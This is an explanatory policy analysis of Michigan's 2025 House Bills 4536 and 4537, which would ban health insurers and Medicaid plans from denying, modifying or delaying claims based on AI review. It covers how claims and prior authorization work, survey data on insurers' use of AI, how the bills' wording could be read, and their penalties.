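# Michigan's 2025–2026 bills on insurers' use of AI in health claim decisions

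## What did Carrie Rheingans propose, and how do insurers decide claims?

State Representative Carrie Rheingans, a Democrat, introduced House Bills 4536 and 4537 in the Michigan Legislature on 3 June 2025. The bills would bar private health insurers and the state's Medicaid program, which covers people with low incomes, from denying, changing or delaying a claim because of a review that used artificial intelligence (AI). A claim is a request for a health plan to pay for care, usually sent by the doctor, hospital or laboratory that provided the care. A growing number of states have updated their rules on coverage decisions to address AI, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organization KFF.

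Rheingans is serving a second term representing the 47th House District, which covers parts of Washtenaw and Jackson counties. Before that, according to the Michigan House Democrats, Rheingans earned master's degrees in public health and social work from the University of Michigan, was project director at the Michigan Public Health Institute, and lectured at the university's School of Social Work.

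### The March 2026 report and the text of the bills

In March 2026 Fox 47 News, a Michigan television station, reported that Rheingans was pushing for two bills that "would require more transparency from insurers" that use AI to process claims, approve care and dictate treatment plans. "AI is not a physician, AI does not have a ..." she told the station, adding that Michigan does not license it as a provider. She feared that insurers' unchecked use of AI would reduce both insurance coverage and hospital services to a bare minimum.

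The station also interviewed Bobby Mukkamala, a doctor with the American Medical Association, the largest national association of US physicians. Mukkamala worried about AI working without guidelines and with "no human backup". He runs a private practice with his wife, and they have had to hire someone just to deal with insurers' approval requirements. He said this work has grown heavier since insurers started using AI for it, and that it takes up staff time that could go to patients. Kristina Giyaur, a partner at MD-RX Law, a New York firm that specializes in taking on insurance companies, expected that many patients would abandon treatment and that prescribers would not have time to keep pressing for it.

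These are the views of people who want restrictions, and the story quoted no insurer in reply. Mukkamala's account of the workload is first-hand but comes from one practice. Fox 47 cited a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, in which 71% of health insurers were using AI or planned to.

The word "transparency" comes from the station, Fox 47. In their quoted remarks, Rheingans, Mukkamala and Giyaur talk about who should decide claims and say almost nothing about what insurers should disclose. Giyaur argued for a human decision-maker when she said that AI "should not be the end instance" in whether a patient receives care. But Fox 47 linked her approval of the Michigan effort to the lack of any rule requiring insurers to disclose their use of AI, so she may well favor disclosure too.

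Readers could not easily check the description against the bills because the story did not identify them. The published version still had a bracketed placeholder marking the bill numbers as pending. Fox 47 disclosed that it had used AI to help convert the broadcast report into a web article. The bills are almost certainly House Bills 4536 and 4537, which the bill-tracking site MichiganVotes lists together under 3 June 2025 on its *Rep. Carrie Rheingans (D-47)* page. Both concern the use of AI tools to make decisions about claims. The page's other entries, which run from November 2024 to 25 June 2026, well after the broadcast, include nothing else on the subject. The closest is House Bill 4407, a far larger proposal to give Michigan a universal, publicly funded health care system called MiCare, with no premiums, co-pays or deductibles. That is the bill Rheingans has promoted in public. The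 Michigan House Democrats' press release page, *Rep. Rheingans’ News*, has several items on MiCare town halls through June 2026 and none announcing the AI bills.

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4536* (2025) would add one sentence to the Insurance Code of 1956, under which an insurer that issues or renews a health insurance policy in the state may not "deny, modify, or delay a claim based on a review using artificial intelligence". *House Bill No. 4537* (2025) would add a matching sentence to the Social Welfare Act of 1939, applying the same prohibition to the state department that runs Medicaid and its contracted health plans.

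So the bills are a ban with no disclosure requirement, and an insurer would not have to tell a patient, a doctor or the state whether it uses AI. The official short title, as given in MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4536* (2025), supports this reading, since it names the use of AI tools to make decisions regarding claims and ends with the word "prohibit". Rheingans introduced a third bill that day, House Bill 4538, which would forbid landlords to use certain software to share pricing information and set rents. It looks as though she wanted to ban particular uses of software that June, and had not drafted a reporting scheme that the station then summarized loosely.

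Rheingans's bills limit who decides claims but, unlike some other legislation, do not require insurers to disclose their use of AI. According to KFF, Utah requires entities that use AI in reviewing whether care is necessary to disclose that use to the public, the state insurance department, the health care providers in their network and each person they cover. A bill in Congress that Barrett (2026), a US representative from Michigan, helped to introduce would require insurers to disclose when they use AI in claims reviews and to give patients the AI-generated information that went into a decision. It would combine disclosure with a limit on who decides, by requiring a licensed professional to make any finding that care is not medically necessary.

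A pure disclosure rule would let an insurer keep denying claims with AI as long as it said so. Rheingans's bills would prohibit that, but they would give patients no new right to learn whether AI had played a part in a denial, so a patient might never suspect that the insurer had broken the law. A regulator could still ask, using whatever powers the state already has.

Fox 47's summary is also broader than the bills because it mentions approvals given before care and the dictating of treatment plans. The bills use only the word "claim", without defining it. How much this matters depends on how a health plan gets from a doctor's request to a payment.

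### How a plan decides whether to pay for a scan

In a hypothetical case, a doctor orders an MRI scan of the lower spine for a woman who has had back pain for two months. She has private coverage from an insurer that Michigan regulates. Before anyone books the scan, the doctor's office checks her plan and finds that it requires prior authorization, which means the office must get approval in advance for the plan to cover the scan. The office sends a request with codes for the scan and the diagnosis, along with the notes from her visits. Mukkamala's practice had to hire somebody to do this work.

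The plan first checks whether her coverage is active, whether the policy includes imaging and whether the form is complete. It then makes the harder judgment of whether the scan is medically necessary, meaning that her condition warrants it. Assessing care against that standard is called utilization review. In this example, the plan's written criteria call for six weeks of physical therapy before this kind of scan, unless there is a warning sign such as new weakness in a leg. A nurse or doctor working for the plan, or a computer program, compares the notes with the criteria.

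Insurers have long used algorithms, in the form of fixed rules or decision trees, to generate approvals at this stage. KFF explains that attention in recent years has turned to software that learns from an insurer's past claims and predicts how a new request should be decided. Much of this decision-making requires looking at the individual patient, but a program can only work with the information it receives. If the woman did her six weeks of therapy at a clinic whose records never reached her doctor, the request will seem to fail the criteria although she has met them. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, but can also call to check.

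The plan may approve the request, ask for more records, approve something less than the doctor wanted, or refuse. A refusal after utilization review is called an adverse determination, a term that also covers a decision to reduce or end a patient's existing coverage. If the plan refuses before the scan has been done or billed, the woman can pay for it herself, wait while the office contests the decision, or go without. Giyaur's fear that people will abandon treatment applies most directly here, since delay alone may make a patient give up.

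If the plan approves the scan, she has it and is done within an hour. When care lasts longer, as in a hospital stay or a course of rehabilitation, the plan can also assess partway through whether the patient still needs to be there and decline to cover further days. Insurers call this concurrent review.

The imaging center now sends its claim. In claims review, the plan decides whether to pay and how much. It compares the codes on the claim with the service it approved, confirms that the woman had coverage on the day of the scan, applies the price in its contract with the center and calculates her share of the cost. The earlier approval helps but does not guarantee payment, because her coverage might have lapsed or the center might have billed for a different scan. If a plan did not require prior authorization, it may first assess medical necessity at this stage, in what insurers call retrospective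 or post-claim review.

Utilization review can therefore happen before, during or after care, and it overlaps with both prior authorization and claims review. Its legal definition varies between states and between state and federal rules, so a law has to specify which stages it covers. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing from the Kansas Legislative Research Department, describes California's 2024 law on AI in coverage decisions as applying to all three stages, but Rheingans's bills don't mention any of them.

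A health plan can deny a submitted claim on medical or administrative grounds. In a medical-necessity denial, the plan concludes that a patient did not need a service, such as a scan. She can respond with clinical evidence, including her symptoms, the therapy she has tried and her doctor's reasons for ordering the scan. An administrative denial does not depend on her condition. If the imaging center left out the diagnosis code, the plan can reject the claim without considering whether the scan was justified, and the center can usually fix the problem by sending a corrected claim. A policy may also exclude a service altogether, as many exclude cosmetic surgery. In that case, better medical records help only if they show that the exclusion does not apply.

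Most state laws on AI in this area make the same distinction. KFF finds that almost all of them concern utilization review, and that they do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a policy excludes the care. The distinction is reasonable in that checking for a missing code takes no medical judgment. But administrative errors also cost patients money, and KFF points out that AI can get even a clerical task wrong if its data are faulty.

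Insurers do not always respect the distinction. The US Department of Labor, which oversees private employers' health plans, sued a large claims administrator, a company that processes claims for employers, alleging that it had automatically denied claims in bulk when the plans' terms required an individual judgment of medical necessity. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients whose claims the company had improperly denied. The allegations concerned automation without human review, which did not necessarily involve AI, because ordinary software has been able to process claims this way for decades.

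If the plan denies the claim after the scan, its contract with the imaging center may determine whether the center or the patient must pay. The woman's first recourse is an internal appeal, in which she or her doctor asks the plan to reconsider. She might send the missing therapy records and a letter explaining why she meets the plan's criteria. If the plan upholds the denial, she may be able to seek an external review by an entity independent of the plan. The Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law of 2010, set minimum standards for internal appeals across private coverage and added the external stage. A patient can also use these routes to contest a refused prior authorization, before she has received the care. Medicaid has its own appeal procedures under federal requirements.

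Hospitals, clinics and patients now use AI too, although Mukkamala described the exchange to Fox 47 as having "a human on one side and AI on the other", which may be how it feels in his office. Hospitals and clinics use it to draft material for prior authorization requests, to prepare claims and, in some cases, to pick the billing codes that bring in the most money. Patients can use AI tools, some of them free, to write appeal letters based on their medical records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. Rheingans's bills would restrict only insurers' use of AI.

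## How do health insurers use AI in claims and prior authorization?

Software handles part of almost every step between a doctor's request and the insurer's payment. Much of this software uses no AI. The AI consists mostly of models that make predictions and models that process language, and a single product may combine both with fixed rules.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

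A fixed rule takes structured data, such as a diagnosis code and the number of therapy visits, and returns an answer written in advance. For the woman with back pain, it might approve the scan if the form meets the plan's criteria and otherwise send the request to a nurse. Identical requests get the same answer, and anyone who can see the rule can work out why a request failed. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, call rules a "time-tested strategy with known limitations". They would rather use AI methods that reflect the judgment of panels of experts and patient representatives.

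A predictive model uses similar data, but an algorithm derives its criteria from past cases instead of a person writing them. Its output is a number, usually a probability. For example, the model might estimate a 94% chance that a clinician would find a scan necessary, and the insurer might approve everything above 90%. If the insurer trained the model on its own past decisions, the model will reproduce the bad ones too. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), warns that such tools can treat an insurer's old denials as reliable evidence that the care was inappropriate. The brief adds that predictive models give little information about what drove a particular result, which makes the result hard to contest.

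Given forty pages of clinic notes, a language model can find the line "PT x 6 wks, no relief", record that the patient completed physical therapy, and draft a summary for a reviewer. A fixed rule could not use that line until someone entered the therapy dates in a form. But a language model can also write something the notes do not support, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice.

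### From the request to a decision

Insurers still receive some prior authorization paperwork by fax. In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a staff report on a survey of insurers, one company described how a tool from a vendor called Cohere processes these requests. The tool first turns paper documents into structured data. It then splits the text into passages by meaning, extracts items such as the clinical reasons for the request, and retrieves the passages relevant to the decision. These extracts go to fixed rules, which can approve the request, or to a clinician, who reviews it by hand. A predictive model also uses patterns in past requests that clinicians reviewed to estimate the probability that this patient's care is medically necessary. If the estimate reaches a preset threshold, the tool approves the request.

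Other insurers told the NAIC that they use AI for only part of this process. Some use it only for intake. One uses it to check whether medical records meet its clinical criteria, and another uses it to pull relevant facts from the records when a drug is subject to step therapy, which requires patients to try a cheaper treatment first.

If the records show the woman's six weeks of therapy, she may be approved almost at once; otherwise, the request goes to a human reviewer. One insurer wrote that it had designed its model to approve a request or pass it on for normal review, "and NOT to deny authorizations". Several said that they let vendors automate approvals but never denials. With this design, a wrong approval costs the insurer money. If the software wrongly fails to approve a request, the patient has to wait, and she could be denied if the reviewer relies on an extract that left out the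 therapy.

Insurers do not always know what kind of model they are using. One company told the NAIC that it used intelliPath, a product of the vendor eviCore, for prior authorization. It had asked eviCore what type of model the product used and had not received an answer. Of the 76 companies in the survey that sell individual policies, 34 had contracts with utilization management vendors that use AI, or were planning or exploring them. A disclosure law that applies only to insurers might therefore produce some disclosures with little information about the models.

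Predictive models can also estimate how long a patient will need care. For a stroke patient in a rehabilitation facility, the model compares facts such as age, diagnosis and mobility with those of earlier patients and estimates the number of days. A plan can use that number to decide when to begin concurrent review. The best-known such product is nH Predict, and patients have sued UnitedHealth over it. In the NAIC survey, four companies listed a model named "SNF Episodic", apparently for stays in skilled nursing facilities, and 14 were using, planning or exploring AI for concurrent review.

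### When the claim arrives

After the scan, the imaging center's claim goes through a series of automated checks that insurers call edits. An edit can stop a claim, send it back or change what the plan pays. Most familiar edits are fixed rules, such as not paying twice for the same scan on the same day. AI can extend these checks to cases that no rule describes exactly, such as two claims that differ slightly but probably cover the same service. Companies told the NAIC that they were already using AI to recommend claims for approval, resolve edits, assess the risk in expensive claims and choose which claims a human examiner should see.

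Insurers can use AI to reduce a payment without denying the claim. Eighteen of the individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for downcoding, in which the plan pays for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. The patient may never hear about it, because the dispute is between the plan and the provider. Rheingans's bills would forbid insurers to "modify" a claim as well as to deny it, so their scope could depend a good deal on whether downcoding counts as modifying a claim.

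Fraud models compare a provider's billing over time with that of other providers and produce a score or a flag for an investigator. Half of the individual-market insurers (38) were using, planning or exploring AI to refer claims for possible fraud, and 22 of them had it in regular use. Insurers also use the scores to speed up payment of claims that look clean, and 18 had AI in regular use for this. A tool that never denies claims can still delay payment of an honest claim that looks unusual.

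### What insurers told state regulators

The NAIC survey is the most detailed public source on how health insurers use AI. Regulators in 16 states, not including Michigan, sent it out on 31 October 2024 and asked for answers by 22 January 2025. Insurers had to respond if they sold policies in a participating state and had earned more than $250 million in premiums nationwide in 2023, or if they had a large share of a market there. Ninety-three companies responded, and 78 of them (84%) were using AI. The regulators' memo on the results, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives a figure of 86 companies (92%) when those planning or exploring AI are included.

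The survey's definition of AI covered "models that can simulate learning in performing tasks" but excluded programs that carry out a predetermined set of rules, so an insurer that used such a program to deny claims in bulk would not have had to report it. The survey also counted generalized linear models, a family of statistical regressions that insurers used long before anyone called them AI. Humphreys points out that the regulators' earlier surveys of car and home insurers excluded these models, which makes it risky to compare health insurers' 92% with the 88% and 70% in those surveys.

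The survey asked about each market separately. These are the answers for individual policies, which 76 of the companies sell.

| Use of AI | Using, planning or exploring | Of these, in production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |
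| Utilization management | 54 (71%) | 40 |
| Deciding whether a patient is eligible for a benefit | 20 (26%) | 10 |
| Referring claims for possible fraud | 38 (50%) | 22 |

Far more companies were using, planning or exploring AI for approvals than for denials, and the gap was similar in the other markets. The counts were 47 for approvals and 7 for denials in small employers' plans, and 45 and 5 in large employers' plans. Still, four insurers reported already using AI to review individual members' requests for possible denial. The survey had no question about whether a person made the final decision in those cases.

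In this survey, 71% of individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for utilization management. Fox 47 News reported that figure as the share of insurers that use or plan to use AI for any purpose, which is actually much higher. The station also reported that 68% "planned" to use AI in approving prior authorizations, but more than half of those companies already had it in production.

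The 71% covers utilization management, a broader term than utilization review that in the survey included wellness programs, so it does not measure how many insurers use AI to decide on care. Companies most often selected preventing hospital readmissions as a purpose (42 of the 54), followed by improving health outcomes (41). Only 24 selected prospective review, which takes place before care, and the same number selected retrospective review.

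The survey's counts of insurers with AI in production for prior authorization conflict. When all the companies using or planning to use AI were asked about each area of their operations, only 18 said they had it in production for prior authorization. Yet 29 of the individual-market insurers alone reported it in production for approvals. Both counts can't be right if the companies understood the two questions the same way. Perhaps some left out their vendors' tools when they answered the general question. Humphreys puts the share in production at 29%, which matches 18 of the 62 answers other than "not applicable". Mello and colleagues cite the same survey for their figure of 37% of insurers using AI for prior authorization. The safest reading is that between a fifth and two-fifths of these insurers had such tools running by January 2025.

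The larger weakness is that insurers described their own practices. The states kept individual answers confidential and agreed not to use them to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which probably encouraged candor but gave insurers little reason to be thorough. Several long answers are identical, which suggests that companies in the same corporate group replied separately, so the 93 responses may reflect fewer than 93 independent choices.

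In the survey, companies also reported what share of their algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered zero and 27 gave a figure between 0.1% and 5%. A small share of algorithms could still handle many cases, since one algorithm may process anywhere from a handful to a million a year. One insurer called the question "a very poorly worded inquiry" and asked whether it should count decisions by number or by impact, which seems a fair complaint.

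Insurers' oversight of their AI was incomplete. According to Humphreys, 21 of 84 companies did not test their algorithms' outcomes for bias, and 15 did not document how accurate those outcomes were. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI.

### Michigan's insurers and Medicaid plans

Michigan patients and doctors have to rely mostly on what insurers choose to publish about their use of AI. The fullest account comes from Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, which has about 5 million members. In *Blue Cross Using AI to Help Members, Reduce Costs*, an article on the company's site, Knake assures members that "we are not letting AI do our jobs and make approval decisions for you". The article describes models that identify members at risk of conditions such as chronic kidney disease, models that forecast a member's costs over 12 months,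 and in-house language models. Among the language models, SecureGPT helps staff edit, summarize and write code, and ContractsGPT searches contracts for savings. The company wants to cut its administrative costs by $600 million in three years and expects more value in future from AI agents that coordinate workflows.

Tricia Keith, the chief executive of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, also made this kind of promise when the company joined an industry pledge on prior authorization in 2025. Under the words "People, not programs" in *Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan Joins Insurers Across the Nation*, she wrote that people, not AI, would determine these decisions. Taken literally, that goes further than most insurers went in the NAIC survey, where they said they didn't automate denials but did describe automating approvals. Insurers also promised in the pledge to answer most electronic requests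 in real time by 2027, which is hard to imagine without some automation.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan may already be approving some requests automatically. As a federal rule requires, the company has published its 2025 prior authorization figures, which cover four sets of plans. Together, these plans received about 1.06 million non-urgent requests, of which the company approved 95.5% at first review and denied 4.4%. In two of the four sets, the median time to decide an urgent request was zero hours, although the averages were about seven and ten hours. This means at least half of the urgent requests in those two sets were decided almost immediately. Automatic approval would explain this, but so would a quick phone call logged afterwards. The figures don't show whether programs approved these requests or, if they did, whether the programs used AI or only fixed rules.

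Priority Health, another large Michigan insurer, discloses more about its criteria than about its software. According to its *Medical criteria for authorizations*, it judges requests for high-tech imaging, genetic testing and radiation oncology by eviCore's criteria. It uses criteria from the company TurningPoint for spine and heart procedures, and a set called InterQual for many elective procedures. Doctors can look these up before sending a request, but the criteria don't show whether a person or a program checks requests against them. Using eviCore's criteria also doesn't mean that Priority Health uses intelliPath, the eviCore product from the NAIC survey.

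Health Alliance Plan, a third Michigan insurer, has promoted a use of AI that has little to do with claims. AIS Health's *MA Insurers Deploy Artificial Intelligence to Bridge Gaps in Care, Communication* (2025) reports that the company promoted AI as a way to notify people about gaps in a member's care, such as an overdue screening.

House Bill 4537 concerns Medicaid, which the NAIC survey did not cover. A more recent study, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), comes from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. MACPAC staff interviewed state and federal officials, Medicaid managed care plans, software vendors, and representatives of providers and patients. According to *Medicaid managed care is dominating* (2026), in the trade publication Becker's, every state and plan interviewed used some automation, and fixed rules were a popular way to determine medical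 necessity. Some states and plans let their tools approve requests without human review. These findings are national, so they show what is common in Medicaid but not what any particular Michigan plan does.

The states and plans in the study stressed that their tools do not deny requests and that a human must review every denial. MACPAC staff had told the commissioners in April 2026 that virtually all of these states and plans reported no automation of "final clinical decision making". That is consistent with automatic approvals only if an approval does not count as a clinical decision, and insurers often seem to use the phrase that way. MACPAC could not check much of this from the outside, and it found that federal and state officials also have limited visibility into plans' use of automation.

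### How hospitals, doctors and patients use AI

Providers may use AI before there is any claim. Ambient scribes draft the visit note from the conversation between doctor and patient, and the draft can go straight into the medical record. Coding software then turns the note into the billing codes that an insurer needs. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such tools, reports 96% accuracy for a Nym Health product that handles coding for more than 250 facilities. In a separate test on anesthesia billing, models matched the institution's codes 88% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been errors by the institution's coders.

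AI scribes and coding tools can raise a bill without anyone lying, because a fuller note documents more of what the doctor did and can justify a code that pays better. Insurers blame these tools for encouraging overcoding, or billing for more than the care warrants, according to the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. An insurer that suspects overcoding has a reason to buy AI for downcoding, or changing a claim to a code that pays less.

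*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters (2026)* tested three commercial language models on writing letters to support prior authorization requests, using 45 physician-validated scenarios. The letters earned more than 97% of the available points on average, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. The models did worse on administrative content, and the researchers identified six categories of information that a clinic's system would have to supply from elsewhere. A persuasive letter may still fail if it lacks something the insurer requires. The researchers graded the letters but did not send them to insurers, so they did not measure how many more approvals a practice like Mukkamala's would get.

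AI can also help after a denial. Mello and colleagues describe tools that predict which denials an insurer is most likely to reverse and then draft the appeal from the patient's records. These tools save effort, but they could also lead a clinic to pass over patients who have sound appeals but whose insurer rarely reverses denials. When the Stanford team assessed AI tools at its own hospital system, it found that some staff who prepare coverage requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it goes wrong.

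Stateline's *AI vs. AI* (2025) describes several businesses and nonprofits that offer patients AI help with denied claims and confusing bills. One of them, Sheer Health, has an app that patients can connect to their health insurance.

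## What would the two bills forbid?

Each bill would add a sentence to state law that an insurer's lawyer could read as a modest limit on automatic denials and a patient's lawyer could read as a ban on much of the software that reviewers use. Which reading prevails depends on a few ordinary words that neither bill defines.

### Who would have to comply

House Bill 4536 would apply to any insurer that "delivers, issues for delivery, or renews" a health insurance policy in Michigan. *The Insurance Code of 1956* defines "insurer" to include health maintenance organizations as well as ordinary insurance companies. In 2016, the Michigan Legislature defined a health insurance policy as one that covers hospital, medical or surgical expenses.

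Michigan's 2022 prior authorization law covers an insurer that delivers, issues, renews "or administers" a plan. House Bill 4536 omits "administers," so it probably leaves out an insurer that only processes claims for an employer that pays them itself. The bill doesn't mention vendors either, but that matters less because it restricts what an insurer may do with a claim, whoever reviewed it. An insurer could hardly avoid the restriction by hiring a company such as eviCore to do the review.

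House Bill 4537 would bind "the department or a contracted health plan". The department is now the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services. The Social Welfare Act already uses "contracted health plan" for the private plans that enroll Medicaid patients, but doesn't define the term. One subsection treats specialty prepaid health plans, which manage behavioral health care, as a kind of contracted health plan, but the next lists them separately, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover them.

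### Deny, modify or delay

None of the three verbs in the bills means "approve", so an insurer could still use AI to approve scans within seconds and to pay claims with no apparent problems, regardless of how a court read the rest of the sentence.

"Modify" could mean lowering a payment or raising it. The word fits downcoding well, since the plan changes the service it pays for, but it would also fit a plan that used AI to find an underpaid claim and raise the payment. Partial payment is also routine. The prompt-payment rules in Michigan's Insurance Code generally require a health plan to pay for the valid services on a claim even when others on it are defective. A plan that used AI to separate the valid services from the defective ones would be modifying the claim or denying part of it.

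"Delay" more naturally means any wait that the AI review caused than a payment that is late under existing law. The same rules give a plan 45 days to pay a clean claim, meaning one with everything the plan needs to pay it, and charge 12% annual interest after that. The plan has 30 days to tell the provider what is wrong with a claim, and the 45-day clock stops while the provider fixes it. An insurer could argue that a claim it pays on day 40 is not delayed, but the word would add little to the bill if it covered only payments that are already late under these rules.

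### Does "claim" include a request for prior authorization?

The wording of existing Michigan law suggests that the bills do not cover prior authorization. That may be the most important point about them for the woman who needs an MRI scan of her back.

Under the prompt-payment rules, a provider has to bill within a year after the date of service. A clean claim lists when and where the provider gave the care and, if the plan required prior authorization, shows that the provider obtained it. These requirements don't fit a scan that has not happened yet. The Legislature has used other words for the stage before care is given. Its 2022 law refers throughout to a prior authorization "request", and the Legislature's definition of an adverse determination covers a "request for a benefit" and decisions made in "prospective review". Rheingans used none of this broader vocabulary, although it appears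 in the act she was amending.

The Medicaid provisions follow the same pattern. The Michigan Legislature's payment rules for Medicaid plans treat the authorization number as something a claim already carries. The federal Medicaid rule *Timely claims payment* (eCFR) defines a claim as a bill for services or a line item. One state law, *The Medicaid False Claim Act* (1977), defines a claim much more broadly, as any attempt to cause the state health department to pay out money under the Social Welfare Act. A request for approval might count as the first step in such an attempt, but that definition applies only within the act, which is a fraud statute.

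The best argument for including prior authorization comes from federal rules for private employers' health plans, which count preauthorization and utilization review among a plan's "claims procedures" (eCFR). The U.S. Department of Labor's FAQ, *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation*, explains that a request for approval is a "preservice claim" if the plan requires approval and otherwise is not a claim. Insurers that cover Michigan employers' staff already work under these rules. If the woman gets her coverage through her job, her insurer may already call the request for her scan a claim.

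A Michigan court would still be more likely to follow the usage in the two acts that the bills would amend. That would leave a large gap, because many insurers use AI in prior authorization. If the plan refuses to authorize the scan and the woman goes without it, no one files a claim. Existing law fills part of the gap for private coverage by requiring a physician to make any adverse determination on a prior authorization request, though a pharmacist may do so for a drug.

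She might also have the scan without approval. The imaging center would then send a claim, and the plan would deny it for lack of prior authorization. If she lacked authorization because of an AI review, her lawyer could argue that the claim denial was based on that review. The argument is decent, but it helps only patients who can risk paying for the care themselves. Adding "or a request for prior authorization" after "claim" would settle the question.

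### "Based on a review using artificial intelligence"

In this phrase, "using" describes the review. The wording covers any denial based on a review that uses AI, even if the AI didn't reach the conclusion. A physician who reads an AI summary of a patient's record before deciding is carrying out a review using AI. Taken literally, then, the bills would forbid much more than denials decided by AI.

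The phrase "based on" supports a narrower reading. People usually say a decision is based on its main reason, not on everything that preceded it. An insurer could argue that when a physician weighs the evidence and denies a claim, the denial is based on the physician's judgment, regardless of the tools used. The bills contain neither "solely", which would have helped the insurer, nor "in whole or in part", which would have helped the patient. They also have no exception for human review.

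The "AI Summary" in *MI HB4536* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, adds two words that are not in the Michigan Legislature's text. According to the summary, the bill would stop insurers from acting "solely" on an AI review and from relying "exclusively" on an AI system. If the bill said "solely", an insurer could let a model recommend every denial as long as a person then added some judgment of their own, and a physician's use of an AI summary would clearly be lawful. BillTrack50's summary therefore makes the bill seem much weaker than it is.

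Other summaries are more accurate. The experimental AI analysis on MichiganVotes describes the bill as prohibiting insurers from using AI to deny, modify or delay claims, which omits the detail about a review but adds no loophole. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4536* (2025) gives the clause correctly but wrongly adds that insurers would have to keep human oversight in claims review. The bill doesn't mention humans. If ordinary software with fixed rules is not AI, an insurer could comply by letting that software deny claims in bulk without anyone looking at them.

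What the bills would forbid depends partly on what counts as AI, and neither bill defines it. The Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services (DIFS) defines AI in its guidance to insurers, but neither bill refers to that definition. The NAIC left fixed rules out of its survey of insurers. A court could also exclude them, or it could count rule-based programs as AI because people have used the term that way for decades.

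### Five cases

What the bills would forbid in everyday cases depends on whether they are read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading used here, a claim is a bill for care already given, AI does not include software that applies fixed rules, and a decision is based on an AI review only if the software's output determined the decision. On the broad reading, a prior authorization request is also a claim, and a decision is based on an AI review whenever AI contributed to the review.

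| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model approves a scan at once | Lawful | Lawful |
| A model declines to approve a scan; a physician then reviews the request and denies it | Lawful | Unlawful |
| A physician denies a claim after relying on an AI summary of the record | Lawful | Unlawful |
| A fixed rule rejects a duplicate claim | Lawful | Unlawful only if AI includes fixed rules |
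| A fraud model holds a claim for three weeks | Unlawful, unless "delay" means missing the payment deadline | Unlawful |

The second case describes the design that several insurers reported to the NAIC. Under the narrow reading, it is lawful for two independent reasons, because the request is not a claim and because the physician made the decision. Under the broad reading, it is forbidden because the model's estimate was part of the process that ended in a denial. Even a court inclined to read the bills broadly might hesitate if the physician never saw the estimate and worked from the full record, since the model would have done little more than sort requests.

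Suppose instead that the physician approves the scan after four days. The AI has delayed the scan if we compare this patient with one whose request the model approved at once, but probably not if we compare this insurer with one that has no model and sends every request to a person. The bills give no way to choose between these comparisons.

The AI summary is a harder case for the narrow reading. If the summary leaves out the woman's six weeks of physical therapy, and the physician reads nothing else, the software's error could lead the physician to deny the claim. The narrow reading would still allow that denial, because a physician made the decision. The broad reading would forbid it, but would also forbid a denial in which the summary was accurate and the physician checked it against every page of the record. To be safe under the broad reading, the insurer would have to avoid using language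 models on any claim it might deny, and it can't know in advance which claims those are.

Rejecting duplicate claims is among the least harmful uses of claims software. Providers generally may not send the same claim again until the 45 days have passed, unless they are correcting a defect. If AI included software that follows fixed rules, an insurer would need a person to reject claims that the provider had no right to send, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result. But if a predictive model compares two slightly different claims and rejects one as a duplicate without anyone checking its answer, the rejection would be unlawful on both readings.

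Surprisingly, the fraud model is the only one of the five cases that the narrow reading probably forbids. The center sent a bill, a model scored it, and the score alone stopped payment. The three-week delay is well inside the 45-day limit, so the insurer would owe no interest, and its best defense is that the payment was never late. The insurer could also have an investigator look at each flagged claim and decide whether to hold it, which would probably satisfy the narrow reading but not the broad one. Rheingans's remarks to Fox 47 were about who decides on patients' care, and she may not have had fraud detection in mind.

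### Who would enforce the ban, and with what penalties?

Neither bill has a penalty of its own, so the general penalties in each act would apply. They are very different.

The director of DIFS has a general power to act on private insurers' violations of the Insurance Code. The insurer is first entitled to a hearing. If the director finds a violation, the director must order the insurer to stop and may add a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, or up to $5,000 if the insurer knew or reasonably should have known it was breaking the law. The fines in one order can't exceed $50,000, which is little for a large insurer. If one order covered 10,000 unlawful denials, the fines would average at most $5 per denial.

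The director can go further and suspend, limit or revoke the insurer's license, or ask the state's Court of Claims for an injunction. If the insurer knowingly defies the order to stop, the fine rises to $20,000 for each violation, and the $50,000 limit doesn't apply. In practice, the first order would work mostly as a warning, because the insurer would stand to lose a lot of money only if it carried on.

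The fines go to the state's general fund, not to patients. House Bill 4536 wouldn't require insurers to reopen claims they had wrongly denied or give patients a right to sue, so the woman with the MRI bill would still have to appeal. A separate bill, listed in MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4719* (2025), may raise the fines. Sponsored by Representative Joseph Aragona, a Republican, it would amend the same penalty section, and the site's AI analysis describes it as increasing civil penalties. The House passed it 102 to 1 in September 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

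House Bill 4537 would fall under a provision of *The Social Welfare Act* (1939) that makes it a misdemeanor to violate the act where no specific penalty exists. *The Michigan Penal Code* (1931) sets the default sentence for such a misdemeanor at up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A Medicaid plan that denied a claim based on an AI review would therefore commit a crime, while a private insurer that did the same would face a civil fine.

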